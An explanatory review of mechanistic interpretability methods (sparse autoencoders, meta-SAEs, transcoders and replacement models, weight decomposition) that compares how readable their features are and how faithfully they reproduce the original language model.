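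A person may be able to describe every feature that the sparse dictionaries learn, yet a model rebuilt from those features may not compute what the original model computes. Showing that the features are interpretable therefore takes different evidence from showing that the rebuilt model matches the original.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. For each token it keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to that list. Single units often respond to several unrelated things. One proposed reason is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has units and so spreads each concept over many of them.

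A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the concepts again by giving each its own feature. In the simplest version, it turns a layer's output x into a list of feature activations f, then rebuilds x from them:

f = max(0, Wx + b), x̂ = Df + c.

It minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f),

where S(f) increases with the features' activity and λ sets the strength of this penalty. Each column of D is a feature's direction, the pattern that the feature adds to the reconstruction when it is active. The whole set of features is called a dictionary.

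A sparse dictionary often has many times more features than its input has numbers, and the sparsity penalty stops it from copying the input. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. The layer's output has 768 numbers, and the largest dictionary has 98,304 features, of which about 44 are active for a typical token.

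### What changes as a dictionary grows

Some researchers had hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain the basic units of the model's computation. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones).

Feature splitting was one reason for doubt. In earlier work by Bricken and colleagues, a small dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text. A larger dictionary split this into three features, one for letters, one for digits and one for base64 that encoded ordinary text.

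Leask and colleagues also found that small dictionaries are incomplete, by moving features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. If adding a feature reduced the reconstruction error, the small dictionary had been missing something, and if the error rose, it already contained similar information. In a dictionary of 1,536 features, 657 had no close match in a dictionary of 768. One of those 657 responds to the phrase "make sure", and the smaller dictionary reconstructed the layer's output much less well on text that activated that feature.

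Large dictionaries have a different problem, because combining concepts into one feature can lower the penalty. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. Six features can cover them all, but a blue square activates two of them. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length 1, their activations add up to 2. A single "blue square" feature, whose direction lies halfway between them, needs an activation of only √2 ≈ 1.41. A dictionary with room for all nine combinations can therefore lower its penalty by learning a feature for each one.

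### A dictionary trained on another dictionary

To test whether a dictionary's 49,152 features were atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second dictionary on the features' directions. These directions are part of the first dictionary's weights, whereas a second stage in greedy training learns from the first stage's outputs. The second dictionary had 2,304 features and used about four of them to rebuild each direction.

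The direction for Albert Einstein, for example, divided into second-level features including ones for science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. The second-level features also resembled those of a similarly small dictionary trained directly on the model. This is good evidence that many first-level features were combinations rather than basic units.

But the second dictionary explained only 55% of the variation in the first one's directions. The rest may include something specific to Einstein that no mixture of scientist, German and celebrity captures. "Einstein" can also still be a good feature for a person to read even though it shares parts with other features, and it may be the most useful description for someone studying how the model answers questions about him.

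Leask and colleagues also tested whether the second-level features could be described. They gave a language model the descriptions of the second-level features that made up a first-level feature, and asked it to pick that first-level feature's description from five options. It was right 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing. The test was fairly easy because the four wrong options were random features. Each second-level description was also based on the first-level features it applied to, about 85 on average, including the one being tested.

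### Letting the second dictionary change the first

The first dictionary was already frozen when the second one trained, so finding that "Einstein" was a combination could not improve it. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, trained the two together. The first dictionary incurs a penalty for every direction the second can easily rebuild:

p = e^(−‖d − d̂‖²/s),

where d is the direction, d̂ is its reconstruction and s sets how quickly the penalty falls as the error grows. Training alternates between the dictionaries, so the second keeps adapting as the first moves away from it.

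On one layer of GPT-2 Large, this reduced the average correlation between features' activity by 7.5%. Levinson also had a language model use each feature's description to tell real examples of that feature's activity from altered ones. The average score rose from 0.230 to 0.248 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Replacing the layer's output with the dictionary's reconstruction raised the language model's loss by 3.1%, compared with 2.5% for a dictionary trained alone.

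These gains are small, and in one of Levinson's own examples the scores fell. In the ordinary dictionary, one feature responded to the word "too" both in "too hot" and in "me too", and its description scored 0.727. Joint training gave each meaning its own feature, as the penalty was meant to do, but their descriptions scored 0.681 and 0.174. Giving a feature a single meaning does not always make it easier to write a description that predicts its activity.

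### Transcoders and replacement models

The second way to stack dictionaries is to put a readable substitute at many layers of the same model. Each layer of a typical language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small fully connected network that processes each token separately. A sparse autoencoder describes the numbers at one point in the model but not how the MLP turns them into the next ones. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) point out that a sparse autoencoder feature typically involves very many MLP units, each with its own nonlinear function, so the steps between features are hard to trace.

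A transcoder avoids this by learning to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input, using a large set of sparse features. Researchers can then swap it in for the MLP and trace how features at one layer affect features at later ones.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer version, in which a feature can contribute to the MLP outputs of its own layer and all later ones. If xₗ is the original model's residual stream at layer l, the features there are

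aₗ = J(Wₗxₗ),

where J sets any total below a threshold to zero. The predicted MLP output adds up contributions from every layer so far:

ŷₗ = D₁ₗa₁ + D₂ₗa₂ + … + Dₗₗaₗ.

Training minimises the squared error ‖ŷₗ − yₗ‖², summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty. The layers of a cross-layer transcoder therefore learn jointly, whereas per-layer transcoders can learn separately. In both cases, each layer's features learn from the original model's activations, not from another transcoder's output.

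Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models. Substituting the transcoder for every MLP produces a replacement model, which keeps the original attention parts.

### Whether the features can be described

On two automated measures, the features were more interpretable than the model's own units, and became more so as the dictionary grew. But Ameisen and colleagues found errors in their own descriptions of features when they could check them thoroughly. For additions of two numbers from 0 to 99, they could plot a feature's response to all 10,000 problems. One feature responded when the first number ended in 6 and the second in 9. When they had seen only examples of text, the researchers thought it responded to any sum ending in 5, so they would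 have wrongly expected it to respond to 7 + 8. They suspect that such mistakes are worse for less orderly subjects, such as a model's refusals.

Feature splitting also affects transcoders. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also became less general as the transcoder grew. Each feature may have a correct description, but a person who wants to know how the model produces "during" has to collect the relevant ones. The researchers grouped such features by hand.

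### How errors accumulate

The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had an average reconstruction error of 11.5%, and the one for Haiku had 21.7%. In a replacement model, an error at one layer changes the input to every layer above. Features in those layers receive inputs unlike any they were trained on, so their errors may be larger than in training.

How much this matters depends on how the errors combine. Suppose each of 17 layers adds an error of size 0.1. If the errors point in unrelated directions, they partly cancel and the total is √17 × 0.1 ≈ 0.41. If they all point the same way, the total is 1.7, or about 4.1 if each layer also enlarges the error it receives by 10%.

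In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained per-layer transcoders for a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. They trained each transcoder separately to preserve the model's final predictions with the other layers unchanged. Replacing a single MLP raised the model's cross-entropy loss by 0.13 to 0.19, so the probability of the correct next token typically fell by 12% to 17%. Replacing all four raised the loss by 0.56 to 0.99, and the probability fell by 43% to 63%. Four separate increases would add up to between 0.52 and 0.76, so replacing the MLPs together raised the loss more than the single-layer results suggest, especially at the upper end.

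### How often the replacement model gives the same answer

The 18-layer replacement model with the largest transcoder predicted the same next token as the original model in 50% of cases. Ameisen and colleagues tested it on varied text, using only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. This excludes the easiest tokens, where a small error would rarely change the prediction, so the rate on ordinary text is probably higher. However, the replacement model kept the original attention components, and replacing those too would add sources of error. Larger transcoders matched the original more often, and cross-layer transcoders did better than per-layer ones.

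*What Happens Inside Agent Memory* (2026) reports a much higher figure. Its replacement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model had the same most likely next token as the original in 98.7% of cases. The test used 50 prompts for each stage of a memory task, so it is weak evidence about varied text chosen because the model was uncertain about the next token. The result shows that a replacement can match the original very closely on a narrow task, but it does not contradict the 50% figure.

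Other 2026 work extends the method to new model components and new kinds of model. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) replaces attention as well as MLPs with sparse features. Each replacement explains more than 60% of the variance in the output it imitates, but these scores are for separate layers. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies transcoders to an image generator, warns that small errors can build up over 16 layers and four rounds of processing and substantially change the picture, so it tests the generator with all 32 MLPs replaced at once.

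### Adding the errors back

For a given prompt, Ameisen and colleagues make the replacement match the original model exactly. They run the original model, record the error yₗ − ŷₗ for every layer and token, and add it to the transcoder's prediction as a constant. If an MLP's true output is 5 and the features supply 4.2, the constant is 0.8. They also fix the attention patterns and scaling factors at their original values. They call the result a local replacement model because the constants are correct only for that prompt.

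Its perfect output doesn't show that the features are sufficient, since the constants supply whatever the features miss. The researchers therefore show the constants as error nodes in their diagrams of how features affect one another. An error node can influence later features, but the diagram doesn't show what produced it. For one example prompt, 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the input tokens through cross-layer features, and the rest came from error nodes. With per-layer transcoders, the share traced to input tokens was 37%.

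Error nodes can also hide the most interesting part of a computation. For example, Haiku refused a deliberately misspelled request for malware, but the researchers could not trace what led to the refusal because almost all the nodes on the misspelled tokens were error nodes.

Even where the features account for most of the model's output, they may compute it differently from the model. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the 18-layer model and its local replacement, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The differences grew considerably over further layers. A diagram is therefore more trustworthy when it shows one feature affecting another a layer or two above than when it shows a long chain of effects.

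Cross-layer features can also hide steps. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders showed a path through seven Copenhagen features at successive layers, which the cross-layer version reduced to features in the first layer. The shorter path is easier to read, but it doesn't show that "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" may reinforce each other from layer to layer, as the per-layer features suggested.

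### Separate or joint training for the transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues found that training the transcoders together let them make up for one another's errors. When all four were trained at once, each receiving the imperfect output of those below, the smallest increase in loss was 0.32, compared with 0.56 when they were trained separately.

The improvement depended on the lower transcoders' errors. When the researchers gave the same transcoders the original model's activations, which should have been easier, the loss rose by between 1.6 and 2.2. The upper transcoders had learned to correct the lower ones' particular mistakes, so they no longer described what the original MLPs do. Allen-Zhu and Li found that joint training improved lower-layer features for the network's own task, but replacement transcoders also have to imitate each layer of an existing model, and low final error does not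 guarantee that they do.

Transcoders trained to reproduce their own layer's output learned more coherent features than those trained on the model's final predictions. A language model judged coherence by looking at several texts that activated a feature and picking out one that did not belong. The features were also more repeatable when researchers trained per-layer transcoders from two random starts and matched each feature with its closest counterpart. The average similarity was 0.81 for training on the layer's output and 0.44 for training on the final predictions.

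In this model, training with a local objective produced features that were easier to describe, but the jointly trained stack computed the right answer more often. The comparison used only one small model and an automated judge. The two objectives also train the transcoder to reproduce different things, so separate training may not be why the features were more coherent.

### Dividing the weights instead

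Bushnaq and colleagues propose a different way to avoid the mismatch between a model and its replacement. Their method divides the model's own weight matrices, including those for attention, into thousands of simple pieces that add up to the originals. It trains them together so that only a few are necessary for any one token and removing the others, in any combination, has little effect on the output. On average, 205 of the roughly 10,000 pieces in use were necessary for each token.

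The original model's loss was 2.71. With random partial removal of the unnecessary pieces it was 2.84, and with the strictest cut-off for which pieces to keep it was 3.02. The original had reached these losses after 27% and 8% of its training, respectively. Replacing just one layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder of 16 million features reduced the model to the level it had reached after 10% of its training. The models are too different for a close comparison, but the GPT-4 result shows how much performance a model can lose when a single layer is replaced with a readable one.

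Feature splitting was also much rarer among the pieces of weight matrices than among transcoder features. When the researchers enlarged a per-layer transcoder from about 4,000 features to 32,000, 57% of the smaller transcoder's features had more than one close match in the larger one. For the pieces of weight matrices, the figure was 2.7% after an eightfold increase in capacity.

The method is still far from a complete account of the model. Its training included a search for the most damaging ways to remove unnecessary pieces. The decomposition withstood about 20 steps of such a search fairly well, but after 160 steps its predictions were almost unrelated to the original model's. The pieces also varied more between random starts, with an average similarity of about 0.5, than the features of transcoders trained on their own layer's output.
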